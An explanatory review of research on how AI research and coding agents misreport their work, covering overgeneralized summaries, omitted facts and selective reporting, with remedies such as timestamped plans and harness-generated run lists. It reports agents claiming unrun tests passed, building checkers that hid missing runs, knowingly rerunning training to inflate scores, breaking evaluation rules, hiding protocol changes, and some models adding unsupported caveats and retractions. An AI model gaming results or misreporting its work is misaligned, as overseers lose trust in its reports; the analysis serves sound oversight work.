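An agent can copy every number correctly and still draw too broad a conclusion. Most of the research on this tests language models summarizing other people's science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for changes from a specific group to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a finding to a recommendation.

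One abstract concluded that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a judgment about safety that wasn't in the conclusion.

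Three of the newer models, ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models overgeneralized least, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals in this respect. For 100 medical articles that human experts had also summarized, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries than in the human ones.

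Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of an overly broad conclusion. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* suggests that models may pick up this habit from scientists' own writing or, during training, from people who prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable.

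Some of these overgeneralizations are minor, such as a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which few readers would notice. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original text and didn't ask whether the broader conclusion was justified. So they measured faithfulness as defined here, and some of the unfaithful summaries may have been true.

A newer test, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured whether five models preserved the level of certainty when they rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a radiologist had given lung disease as one possible explanation for something on a scan, and the model presented it as the cause. On average, the models changed the level of certainty in 30% to 49% of sentences. When rewriting scientific findings as news, the worst model changed it in 75%. Most models were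 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

These were mostly small, inexpensive models, and another language model judged the changes. People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the exact rates depend on the judge. But the shift toward certainty matters for recursive summarization, where small changes can add up. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. For scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round. The laboratory's "may reduce lying in small models" could become "reduces lying" after four levels of summarization, without any single model making a large change.

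Research agents also overgeneralize from their own data. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave agents a simulated particle detector and asked whether light arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 by two other models, the agent's data supported its result but not its explanation. Either the data contradicted the explanation, or the agent claimed the explanation held in conditions it hadn't tested.

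Three of the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons. They measured how much of the light arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event, and at ten meters from the detector this share was higher for electrons. But events differ in length, and a few late flashes can stretch an electron event so that nearly all its light falls in the first quarter. In the same data, 37% of the light from muons arrived within a fixed window of one nanosecond, compared with only 17% for electrons. The difference the agents had relied on also disappeared by 25 meters.

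None of the three agents tried the fixed window. They had reported their numbers correctly, so a checker who only compared those numbers with the result files would have found nothing wrong. The evidence against their explanation was in the record, but someone had to do a new calculation to see it.

### Whether newer models are more faithful

The similar failure rates in *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and the later benchmark can't show whether agents have improved. *MLR-Bench* reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases, often after their code had failed to run, but its experiments covered only ten tasks, with an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the later benchmark, 84% of papers failed the integrity check, but that figure includes any paper that failed even one criterion, such as by overstating the number of seeds.

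Comparing models from one company on the same 15 problems is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol met 89% of the integrity criteria, and the newer GPT-6 Astra met 98%. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 met 65%, Opus 5 just under 60% and Opus 5.5 90%. The newest model from each company was the most faithful, but progress wasn't steady. Opus 5 was better at the research than Opus 4.8, meeting 67% of the scientific criteria against 60%, but reported it less faithfully.

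The spread between agents is larger than differences in the task or the length of the work can explain. All nine agents worked on the same problems under the same rules. Papers that failed the integrity check took a median of 9.2 hours, compared with 2.3 for papers that passed, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this relationship disappears once they account for which agent did the work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was slow and often unfaithful, but its longer runs weren't clearly worse than its shorter ones.

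Some agents may also pass by writing less, since a paper with fewer numbers has fewer chances to get one wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues extracted an average of 28 numbers per paper from four papers by GPT-6 Astra, and 236 per paper from 14 papers by Claude Opus 5. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 104 numbers in the papers the researchers examined, yet Sol passed six times and Opus 4.8 never did. GPT-6 Astra's papers were also the most complete.

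The agents ran in different harnesses, so the table compares whole systems and not just models. For a laboratory, this matters less than the size of the gap between agents. An average failure rate across all nine would greatly overstate the failure rate of GPT-6 Astra's reports and understate that of reports from the bottom six. The laboratory needs to know which agent wrote a report, and to retest that agent whenever its model or harness changes.

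Some of the newest models now err toward excessive caution rather than overgeneralization. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra retracted 8% of the claims in the paragraphs and softened another 38%. No other model retracted more than 1%. GPT models from GPT-5.5 on also added clearly more caveats that the paragraph didn't support than the papers' authors had, while Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none.

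Many of the retractions were improvements. In a version of the test that asked the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns, two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and that 13 of these were justified and one was unnecessary. The added caveats were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were justified and three were wrong.

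The wording of the request mattered a lot. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the extra caveats disappeared. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6 Astra retracted claims about as often as it did for peer review. A similar request had made most of the 2025 models broaden their conclusions.

Excessive caution can also make a summary unfaithful. One paper reported that the journal *eLife*'s summaries simplify the science more, and its readability scores supported this. GPT-6 Astra replaced the claim with "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". If an agent weakened a well-supported finding about lying in the same way, the laboratory might abandon a training method that works.

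## Omission: what the summary leaves out

A summary can be faithful in every sentence and still mislead, as a report on the hundred runs would if it never mentioned refusals.

An omission is material if adding the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion. Checking for material omissions is more useful than counting all omissions, since any short report leaves out nearly all of the record. In principle, we could test whether an omission is material by giving one group of readers the summary as it stands, giving another group the same summary with the missing fact added, and comparing their conclusions.

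Whether an omission matters depends on the decision the reader is making. A laboratory head deciding about her next model needs the refusal rates. An engineer estimating next month's computing bill doesn't, but he needs to know how many runs crashed. It also depends on the size of the main effect. Failing to mention fifteen unclassified conversations per run matters when the new method's advantage is six percentage points, but would hardly matter if it were sixty.

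### Failed checks, changed rules and crashed runs

A failed sanity check is often important enough to include in the summary. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that measured how much a set of embeddings (numerical representations of data) improved a predictive model. The agent planned to repeat the analysis with the embeddings shuffled, which destroys the information in them, and with different random seeds. These controls should have shown little effect, but they produced changes as large as the real embeddings did. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for when to qualify its claim, but it didn't apply the rule in its abstract, which presented the gain as a finding. A reviewer reran the code and got the same numbers, so recomputing them could not have exposed the problem. Once the agent corrected the omission, the main result became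 "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

An agent can ignore a failed check while analyzing its results, or it can notice a problem and leave it out of the report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists these as separate faults, but a person who has only the report can't tell which one happened. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the agents' code and raw model calls in two case studies and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

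Changes of protocol are harder to judge because researchers often have good reasons for them. Two agents in Lee and colleagues' benchmark changed a test that had gone badly. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was checking whether small, low-compute plasma simulations reproduced published full-size ones. The small simulations failed its declared test at two of four points. It argued that a different comparison was fairer, but it also reported the failure and its size in its paper, so readers can reject the argument if they find it unconvincing.

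Claude Fable 5 was looking for a more efficient way to train models of atomic forces, and some of its measurements exceeded a limit on the method's noise. It changed its conventions for analyzing them but wrote that all comparisons followed "conventions fixed before the paired runs were launched". Omitting the change matters because readers rightly put more trust in a test that the researcher couldn't adjust afterwards.

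A summary can usually omit a crashed run that the agent repeated. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's first quick test of its code crashed on a line that printed some numbers. The agent decided that the test was "essentially passing" and later trained its models without this problem, so readers of the final paper don't need to know about the crash.

A crash can also be a result. Suppose nine of the fifty runs with the new method crashed because training became unstable, none of the ordinary runs did, and the agent restarted the nine with new seeds. The average lie rates would look normal because they include only completed runs. The laboratory would still want to know about the crashes, because training its next large model with the new method might have an 18% chance of failing.

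Disclosing a rerun also matters when the agent has already seen some results. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped a series of quantum-circuit simulations after it found an error that canceled part of the effect it was studying. It kept the invalid runs and disclosed them as a failed attempt, then fixed the error and reran all sixteen circuits. The disclosure lets a reader check that the agent discarded the runs because of the error and not because of their results.

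### Final messages from 5,851 coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, tried to measure how much agents leave out. They used a release of *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of sessions from open-source developers who chose to log their work with coding agents. The release contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 actions, such as opening a file or running a command. The sessions are software development rather than research. A developer asks for changes to a program, and the agent makes them and finishes with a short message. But developers often rely on that message much as the head of a laboratory relies on a report.

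The researchers compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final message. A small language model split the final message into claims. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message had four claims.

Their first measure, omission, is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Mean omission was 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so the average message referred to about one action in eleven.

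Much of the measured omission follows from the messages being short. The matching procedure links each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover at most four of 59 actions, and omission can't fall below 0.93. Shorter sessions pull the mean below that. If an agent made 39 separate edits and wrote "I renamed the function in all 39 files", the measure would count 38 edits as omitted. The measure also uses only the last message, although the log covers the whole session and the agent may have described earlier work in previous messages.

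The measure also gives every action equal weight. The sessions contain 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting folders and their contents. A message that leaves out one of these commands scores no worse than one that leaves out opening a file.

The second measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the final message alone. A language model read the message and listed the actions it implied, using six types such as "read", "write" and "execute". The researchers scored the list with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match:

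F1 = 2 × correctly listed actions ÷ (listed actions + logged actions)

The mean F1 was 0.202 and the median 0.143. Message length limits this score too. If a message mentions four of 59 actions, a reader who lists all four correctly gets an F1 of only 0.13. The instructions also told the model not to add actions that the agent had plausibly taken, so a developer who knows that agents usually read a file before editing it would do better. But even a perfect score would show only that the reader knew how many files the agent had read, not which ones or what it found.

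### Whether agents report the plan instead of the work

The third measure, the repair index, asks whether the final message resembles the plan more than the work. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two lists, meaning the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, even if other steps come in between. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ number of planned steps

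repair index = (LCS(message, plan) − LCS(message, log)) ÷ number of claims

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write a fix and run the tests. It reads two files, writes the fix and stops. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. The agent then claims in its final message that it wrote the fix and ran the tests. Both claimed steps are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so the repair index is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

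Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair index was exactly zero and 39% of sessions had a positive score, so the messages didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose with divergence, with a Spearman correlation (a rank correlation from −1 to 1) of 0.55. The researchers concluded that when agents abandon their plans, their reports drift back toward those plans.

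Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the agent executed every planned step in order, the plan is a subsequence of the log. Any series of steps that the message shares with the plan is then in the log too, so the repair index can't be positive. More generally, each planned step that is missing from the log can raise the difference between the two LCS values by at most one, which gives an upper limit:

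repair index ≤ divergence × number of planned steps ÷ number of claims

This limit rises with divergence even if the agent ignores its plan when it writes the message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and message, which barely changed their result, but the limit applies at any length. They could have estimated the limit's effect by pairing each plan and log with a message from an unrelated session and recomputing the correlation. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the 0.55 correlation reflects what agents do. Some of it probably does, because the median score was positive in the most divergent sessions, which the definitions allow but don't require.

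### "All tests pass"

The hand-checked examples are more informative than the averages. The table shows five claims from final messages. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge changes into a project.)

| Claim | What the agent did, according to the log | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Read files and searched the test files for text, but never ran a test | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Edited files and checked their status, but never uploaded them | No |
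| "Created PR #117." | Looked at the results of an automated run and some settings files, but never created a pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | Merged two versions, resolved the conflicts and saved the result | Yes |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | Posted the comment | Yes |

The claim "all tests pass" is unfaithful, and it also omits the material fact that the agent hadn't run any tests. A developer who knew this would probably run the tests before using the code. About a third of all claims stated outcomes like this one. The researchers suggest that software for reviewing agents' work should flag an outcome claim if the log contains no action that could have verified it.

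We don't know how common such claims are, because the method for counting them failed validation. Simple rules settled 45% of the claims, for instance by looking for a named file in the log, and an LLM judge decided most of the others. The researchers checked 99 of the judge's verdicts by hand. The judge had found support for 67% of these claims, while the human reader found it for 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the judge found support and the human reader did not.

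The judge's verdicts imply that 35% of all claims lacked support. Because the judge was lenient, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat this as a lower bound and base no conclusions on it. The human reader's much higher figure isn't a good estimate either, because the sample contained only claims that the rules couldn't settle. The judge also helped match claims to actions, so its leniency probably made omission look slightly less common than it was.

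The researchers also looked for warning signs that a session had gone wrong, and mostly didn't find any. Recoverability had no correlation with divergence. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan, although the confidence interval allows for a modest effect in either direction. The researchers write in their abstract that omission didn't depend on whether a session later needed human correction, but in their regression they found that omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in those sessions. That difference is too small to help anyone recognize a bad session from its final message.

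### What readers can learn from a report

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of these problems by testing whether a reader could answer questions about the work. An agent tackled 37 real software issues in four stages: investigating the problem, fixing it, running tests and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model picked nontrivial facts from the full record and wrote questions about them. The model then scored 52% on the questions when given all the agent's reports so far and 93% when given the full record.

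Many of the missing facts seem important. On the questions that two models independently picked as mattering for supervising the agent, the scores were 55% and 91%. For the 30 issues that the agent fixed, the final reports still supported only 57% of the answers, although the last instruction had explicitly asked about remaining risks. In one case, the agent discovered that changing a password and then opening the site on another device could cause a server error for some kinds of user account, but it never explained this in its progress reports.

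Xu and colleagues also ran something close to a direct test of materiality. A language model acted as the supervisor and used the agent's reports to write its next instructions. Adding a fact that the reports had not conveyed changed the instructions 19 percentage points more often than adding a fact they had already conveyed. There was weaker evidence that the new instructions used the added fact, and human supervisors might react differently.

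Two people examined a sample of the lost facts. By either person's labels, more than half were facts that the reports mentioned without enough detail. Adding a bare mention of such a fact didn't improve the answers. Adding the supporting evidence raised scores by 19 points compared with a bare mention, though the evidence was chosen with knowledge of the correct answers. So if the laboratory's agent wrote that "some conversations were hard to classify", it would mention the problem but leave out the important details, that the script counted those conversations as honest and that nearly all of them came from the new method.

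Lack of space is only one cause of omission. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, scores on the experiment's questions rose from 67% to 75%.

Language models wrote, answered and graded the questions behind these numbers, and such models may favor exact details like file names. But when the researchers repeated the whole measurement with a DeepSeek model, the gap between reports and record was again about 40 points.

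### Forty-one out of forty-one

In both coding studies, the missing information was somewhere in the record. An agent can also leave out work that it planned and never did, in which case the result files contain nothing to find. Lee and colleagues traced how this happened with the completion checker that reported 41 of 41 runs. Claude Fable 5 had built it while comparing kernels, which are mathematical functions, in a quantum algorithm:

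1. The agent wrote a plan. One part of it called for four families of kernels at two sizes each, which makes eight runs.
2. The agent wrote a program to launch its experiments, but listed these four families at only the larger size.
3. More than 500 steps later, it wrote a completion checker, which took its list of expected runs from the launch program.
4. The checker found a result for every run on that list and printed "41 / 41", with no missing outputs.
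5. The agent reported that it had no outstanding experiments.

The checker could detect a run that had crashed, but not one that the agent had forgotten to launch. The agent was still relying on the checker 2,000 steps after writing the plan. Lee and colleagues found no sign that the agent had decided to drop the four runs.

Without doing those runs, nobody can say whether they would have changed the paper's scientific conclusions. But the omission still matters, because a reader who took "41/41" to mean that the agent had carried out its plan would have been wrong.

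Other agents passed similar checks. Claude Opus 4.8 had to test a method on four problems, each with two hardware layouts. Its check listed all eight combinations but looked for results from only one layout, and the agent recorded a pass for both. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 24 of its own checks although a required comparison was missing. It ran the comparison after feedback based on the task's requirements pointed out the omission.

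A completeness check should use a reference fixed before the work began, such as the original plan or the task description. If the list of expected runs comes from the launch program, any mistake in that program carries over into the check. A reader who sees "41/41" should therefore find out where the expected total came from.

An agent can still depart from a plan fixed in advance. For one problem in the benchmark, a scientist ruled that agents could add points to make their planned grid of experiments finer but couldn't remove points to hide unfavorable results, and had to disclose any additions or deletions. A reader then has both the plan and a list of changes to it. In practice, 128 of the 135 papers came with inadequate files or records. The requirements included a plan timestamped before the evaluation, training logs for each seed and a record of attempted work.

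Another approach is to require the agent to report everything. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, recommends giving every experiment, including failures, its own subsection in the report, on the principle that "if it is not in the report, it did not happen". This rule keeps an agent from losing results when its working memory fills up. It wouldn't have exposed the four missing runs, because they never took place. A report with a hundred subsections would also need its own summary.

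The head of the laboratory could save the agent's plan before the first run, somewhere the agent can't edit it, and compare the finished work with that copy. She would then notice if the agent had trained 96 models instead of 100. She would not learn about the refusals if the plan never mentioned them, so she should also decide in advance what the report must cover, including refusals, unclassified conversations, crashes and failed sanity checks. Someone would still have to search the record for problems she hadn't thought to list.

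## Selective reporting: which results are chosen for the summary

Selective reporting means choosing which results to report by how they came out, without saying so. An agent can mislead the reader this way even if it finishes every run in its plan and saves all the results. Suppose the laboratory's agent tries twenty variants of a training method and writes: "We trained a model with variant 14 and tested it on 500 conversations. It lied in 22% of them. Ordinary models lie in 30%." All three sentences are true, and a checker would find support for them in the record. But if the agent picked variant 14 because it had the lowest lie rate of the twenty, the reader can't tell whether the variant reduces lying or scored well by chance.

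When an agent reports selectively, running more experiments makes its findings less reliable, because it has more results to choose from. Without selective reporting, more experiments usually make a finding more reliable. A person who needs a week for each experiment has few results to choose from, but an agent can run a hundred experiments overnight.

### The best of twenty useless methods

Suppose none of the twenty variants has any effect. Models trained with them lie in 30% of conversations on average, and chance moves individual runs up or down with a standard deviation of four percentage points. If the noise follows a normal distribution, we can calculate how good the best run will look. The best of *N* runs falls short of a given score only if all *N* runs do. So if one run falls short with probability *p*, the best run falls short with probability *p*^*N*. Working out the average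 of the best score from this gives:

| Runs to choose from | Expected lead of the best run over the average | Expected lie rate of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations | 30.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 23.8% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 22.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 20.0% |

The best of ten useless variants would look about as good as the new method did in the hundred runs, where its lie rate averaged 24%. With more than ten variants, the best one's lead grows slowly, but ten runs are already enough to produce a false success.

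Stating *N* lets the reader correct for this. If the agent had chosen variant 14 in advance, the chance of it getting a lie rate of 22% or lower by luck would have been about 2%. With twenty variants, the chance that at least one does that well is 37%. The reader also needs to know how much the runs vary, since a result of 22% would be convincing if they usually differed by half a percentage point. *N* has to include everything the agent could have reported. An agent that calculates five measures of lying for each variant has a hundred results to choose from. Those results will be correlated, so the best of them will lead by less than the table suggests.

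The other correction is to retest the winning variant. If the agent trains ten new models with variant 14, their average lie rate will probably be within a point or two of 30%. The agent must report this new average without mixing in the original 22%. If it retests other variants until one passes, it must report those attempts too.

The rerun has to repeat the step that introduced the luck. With 500 test conversations, the choice of conversations alone produces a standard deviation of about two points, and the training seed produces the rest of the four-point spread. If the agent tests the winning model on 500 new conversations, about 5.5 points of its expected 7.5-point lead will remain. If it trains a new model with the same variant, the whole lead will disappear on average. A laboratory needs the first test if it plans to release that exact model, and the second if it plans to train its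 next model with variant 14.

### Choosing openly

Researchers have to select, since nobody can follow up every idea. Selection is legitimate if the researcher discloses it and then confirms the chosen result on fresh data.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much effect this kind of selection can have. The researchers gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether an American flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. The agents could test their programs on one set of flights, and the researchers scored the final versions on a million others. The score, AUC, is the chance that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148, and a typical attempt raised this to about 0.74.

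Making three attempts and keeping the one that did best on the first set of flights raised the median final score by a further 0.0081. With ten attempts, the gain was 0.0136. These gains were real, because the researchers discarded any attempts that broke the rules, chose the best of the rest on one set of flights, and scored it on another. But both sets came from the same year. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code, so even a result properly confirmed on separate data can overstate how well something will work later.

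*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) covers 5,024 recorded runs of small coding agents. Three modified versions of one agent did better than the original in a first round of tests, and a summary of that round alone could have reported three improvements. On new tasks, two of them did slightly worse than the original, by 0.35 and 0.39 percentage points. The third did 4.1 points better, a large gain compared with the noise between runs, but it failed a test of whether the gain held across different software projects, and the paper does not call it an improvement.

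### How much identical runs differ

An agent can gain more by picking results when the results are noisier. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured this noise by running six pairings of a harness and a model 52 times each, with the same data, instructions and computing budget. Within a typical pairing, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0107. The averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095, so the choice of run mattered about as much as the choice of system.

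Each of the six pairings of model and harness had at least one run that beat the average of every other pairing, so a report could rank them in almost any order by choosing which runs to show. Even without deliberate selection, averages of three runs put the weaker of two harnesses ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible comparisons. Reliably detecting the largest gap between two harnesses on the same model would have taken about 66 runs of each.

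The seven best scores in the experiment also came from runs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs did so, either by training on flights reserved for testing or by letting a prediction depend on the other flights in the same batch. Excluding these ten lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the averages.

Reporting only the best result therefore raises the chance that the reported run cheated. A randomly chosen run had a 3% chance of having broken a rule. If someone drew ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the one with the highest score, that chance would be at least 20%. The best result in an agent's report is therefore the one whose code most needs to be checked by a person.

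### Rerunning until the score improves

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe agents that took advantage of this kind of noise. Their organization, Epoch AI, built InnovationEval, an evaluation in which agents try to invent a new technique for training language models. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each. It then compared their results with those of SDPO, a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

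Neither agent made much progress, and both began to repeat nearly identical training runs. Each rerun was another chance to get a high score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all.

According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, which is a particularly effective way to inflate a score. Suppose an agent tests ten equally good runs on four datasets, each with its own independent noise. Averaging over the four datasets halves the noise, so the best average score exceeds the runs' true performance by about 0.77 standard deviations of the noise on one dataset. If the agent instead picks the best run separately for each dataset, the excess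 is about 1.54 standard deviations. No single model in the experiment performed as well as the combined result.

In Epoch's corrected results, Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method. The drop is partly due to the slower training, so it doesn't measure selective reporting alone.

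Both agents also barely acknowledged earlier work that their own reasoning showed they had used, while describing their techniques in detail even though those techniques had little effect. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. Checking each sentence against the record would have missed most of their problems.

### How common it is

Estimates of how often agents report selectively vary widely. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gives some of the highest. In that study, eight combinations of model and harness each carried out 100 research tasks, and an AI judge examined all 800 projects. The judge found overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78% of them, omission of critical limitations in 62%, and unaddressed contrary evidence in 61%. In one project, the agent found that its baseline was broken, didn't make the one-line fix, and opened the abstract with a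 claim that depended on that baseline.

The judge in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, failed papers on only about 5% of the criteria for selective reporting. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which found no hidden experiments in its two case studies, describes agents giving up marketable claims in favor of negative results. But those agents were selective about reviews. According to the trade publication R&D World, they gave too much weight to their most lenient automated reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance.

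Task incentives could explain part of the gap. Agents in InnovationEval had to beat a score, which rewards a lucky run, whereas Lee and colleagues asked for papers and gave agents rules of conduct. But the AutoResearch figures are high even for tasks without a numerical target. Only 30 of the 100 tasks had such a target, accounting for 240 of the 800 projects. Even if the agents concealed negative results in all 240, they must have done so in about 69% of the 560 open-ended projects to reach the overall rate of 78%.

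Differences between the judges probably explain more. The 78% figure counts overclaiming as well as concealed negative results, so it covers much more than selective reporting. The AutoResearch judge also had to write about every stage of each project, and an automated checker sent back analyses that weren't thorough enough. That may have encouraged the judge to find faults, and it recorded almost 16 kinds of failure per project. It agreed well with human experts on 50 projects (a kappa of 0.75), but the experts had used those same projects to refine the failure categories.

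The judge in Lee and colleagues' benchmark may have missed cases of selective reporting because it could find a discarded run only if the agent had saved some trace of it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also warn that a judge may check only a few headline numbers in each paper. Checking that a number is accurate does not show whether it was the best of twenty results.

So the rate of selective reporting in the strict sense is probably between 5% and 78%. Having one judge apply the same definition to both sets of projects would narrow that range considerably.

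### Habit or intent

An agent that reports only its best result may be trying to fool the reader, or it may have mistaken luck for progress. The report misleads the reader either way, but a deceptive agent will also look for ways around the safeguards.

There is good evidence that agents often mislead themselves. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyzed existing logs, including eight runs in which agents tried to train a small language model faster. In those runs, only 16% of the results that agents interpreted as improvements beat the best result so far. Agents still built later experiments on 91% of these supposed improvements, compared with 20% of the results they interpreted as no improvement. An agent that knew a result was luck would have little reason to build on it. In a set of chip-design tasks, 29% of the supposed improvements were real, but agents built on results about as often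 whether or not they considered them improvements, so that behavior is weak evidence of what they believed.

Agents also write down facts that a deceiver would hide. In 82.5% of the AutoResearch projects, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work during self-review but left its conclusion unchanged. The paper attributes this to the systems not requiring agents to revise the report after self-review. Fabricated results ranged from 3 projects for the best systems to 36 for the worst, but concealment and overclaiming were about equally common across all eight systems. That similarity fits a shared habit of writing up work as a success, possibly learned from human papers.

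The strongest evidence of possible deception comes from InnovationEval, where transcripts show that both agents recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. Agents in Anthropic's trial of automated researchers also exploited noise, by resubmitting work to be scored again. Reporting a score that you know is inflated without explaining why is close to deception, but Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also make no claim about the intent behind the rule-breaking in their experiment.

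Experiments could test this more directly. Researchers could tell some agents that a reviewer will see every run, and others that the reviewer will see only the paper. If agents disclosed reruns only when they expected someone to notice, confusion would be a poor explanation for the omissions. Explicit instructions may also help. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which a user repeatedly pressed agents to raise a visible test score. Agents exploited the test earlier under more pressure, but telling them not to use the test's answers mostly stopped them. A laboratory should therefore at least tell its agents to disclose every rerun, although this will not stop an agent that is willing to ignore instructions.

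### What registration changed in medicine

Selective reporting was common long before AI. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the results that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. Doctors who read every published article would still have had a badly distorted picture of these drugs.

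From 2005, leading medical journals required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Registration made missing trials easier to notice, because anyone could check whether a registered trial's results had appeared. It didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes, which means featuring a different outcome from the one they had planned because it came out better. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials from five top journals against their plans and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to send the journal a correction letter. The journals had published these articles even though the plans were available.

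AI could make that comparison much faster, since a language model can read a plan and a paper in minutes. Other parts of the precedent apply less well to AI agents. An agent can run twenty experiments of five minutes each, see which idea works, and then write a plan for testing it, whereas a drug company can't secretly run a three-year trial twenty times before registering one.

### Plans, run lists and denominators

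A timestamped plan is useful only if it predates the first run on the question, including trial runs. The laboratory can check this against the harness's log. The plan should fix the number of runs, the main measure, how to treat crashes, and when the agent will stop. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) sets good rules of this kind for a project that searches for better training algorithms. Failed seeds count toward the result, so nobody may average over only the successful ones. The winning candidate can't change once the search ends. The final evaluation trains it from scratch on problems withheld during the search, so it can't benefit from a lucky checkpoint or a familiar test.

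Plans shouldn't prevent agents from exploring, since many good findings are unplanned. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka label every result in their paper as planned or unplanned. For example, they planned the comparison of variation within and between pairings, but chose the best-of-several analysis after scoring the runs. Readers can treat the unplanned results as ideas that need another test.

A full list of runs can expose selective reporting that a plan can't rule out. Each row should give a run's start time, settings, status and score, and whether the report uses the result. In InnovationEval, such a list would have shown runs with nearly identical settings, with only the highest-scoring ones marked as used. The harness or the scheduler that assigns computing time should produce the list, not the agent.

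Even an automatic list can miss runs. An agent could write one script that trains twenty models and saves only the best, and the harness would log a single command. Computing time is harder to hide. If an agent used 3,000 GPU-hours and the listed runs account for 1,900, someone should ask what the other 1,100 were used for. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka metered the processor time of every Python process their agents started, including those launched by other processes, so this kind of accounting is practical.

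None of these studies tested whether plans or run lists reduce selective reporting by agents. Lee and colleagues' agents mostly failed to supply adequate records, which suggests that asking for plans or run lists isn't enough. The request would be harder to ignore if the harness rejected any report whose run list didn't match the computing bill.

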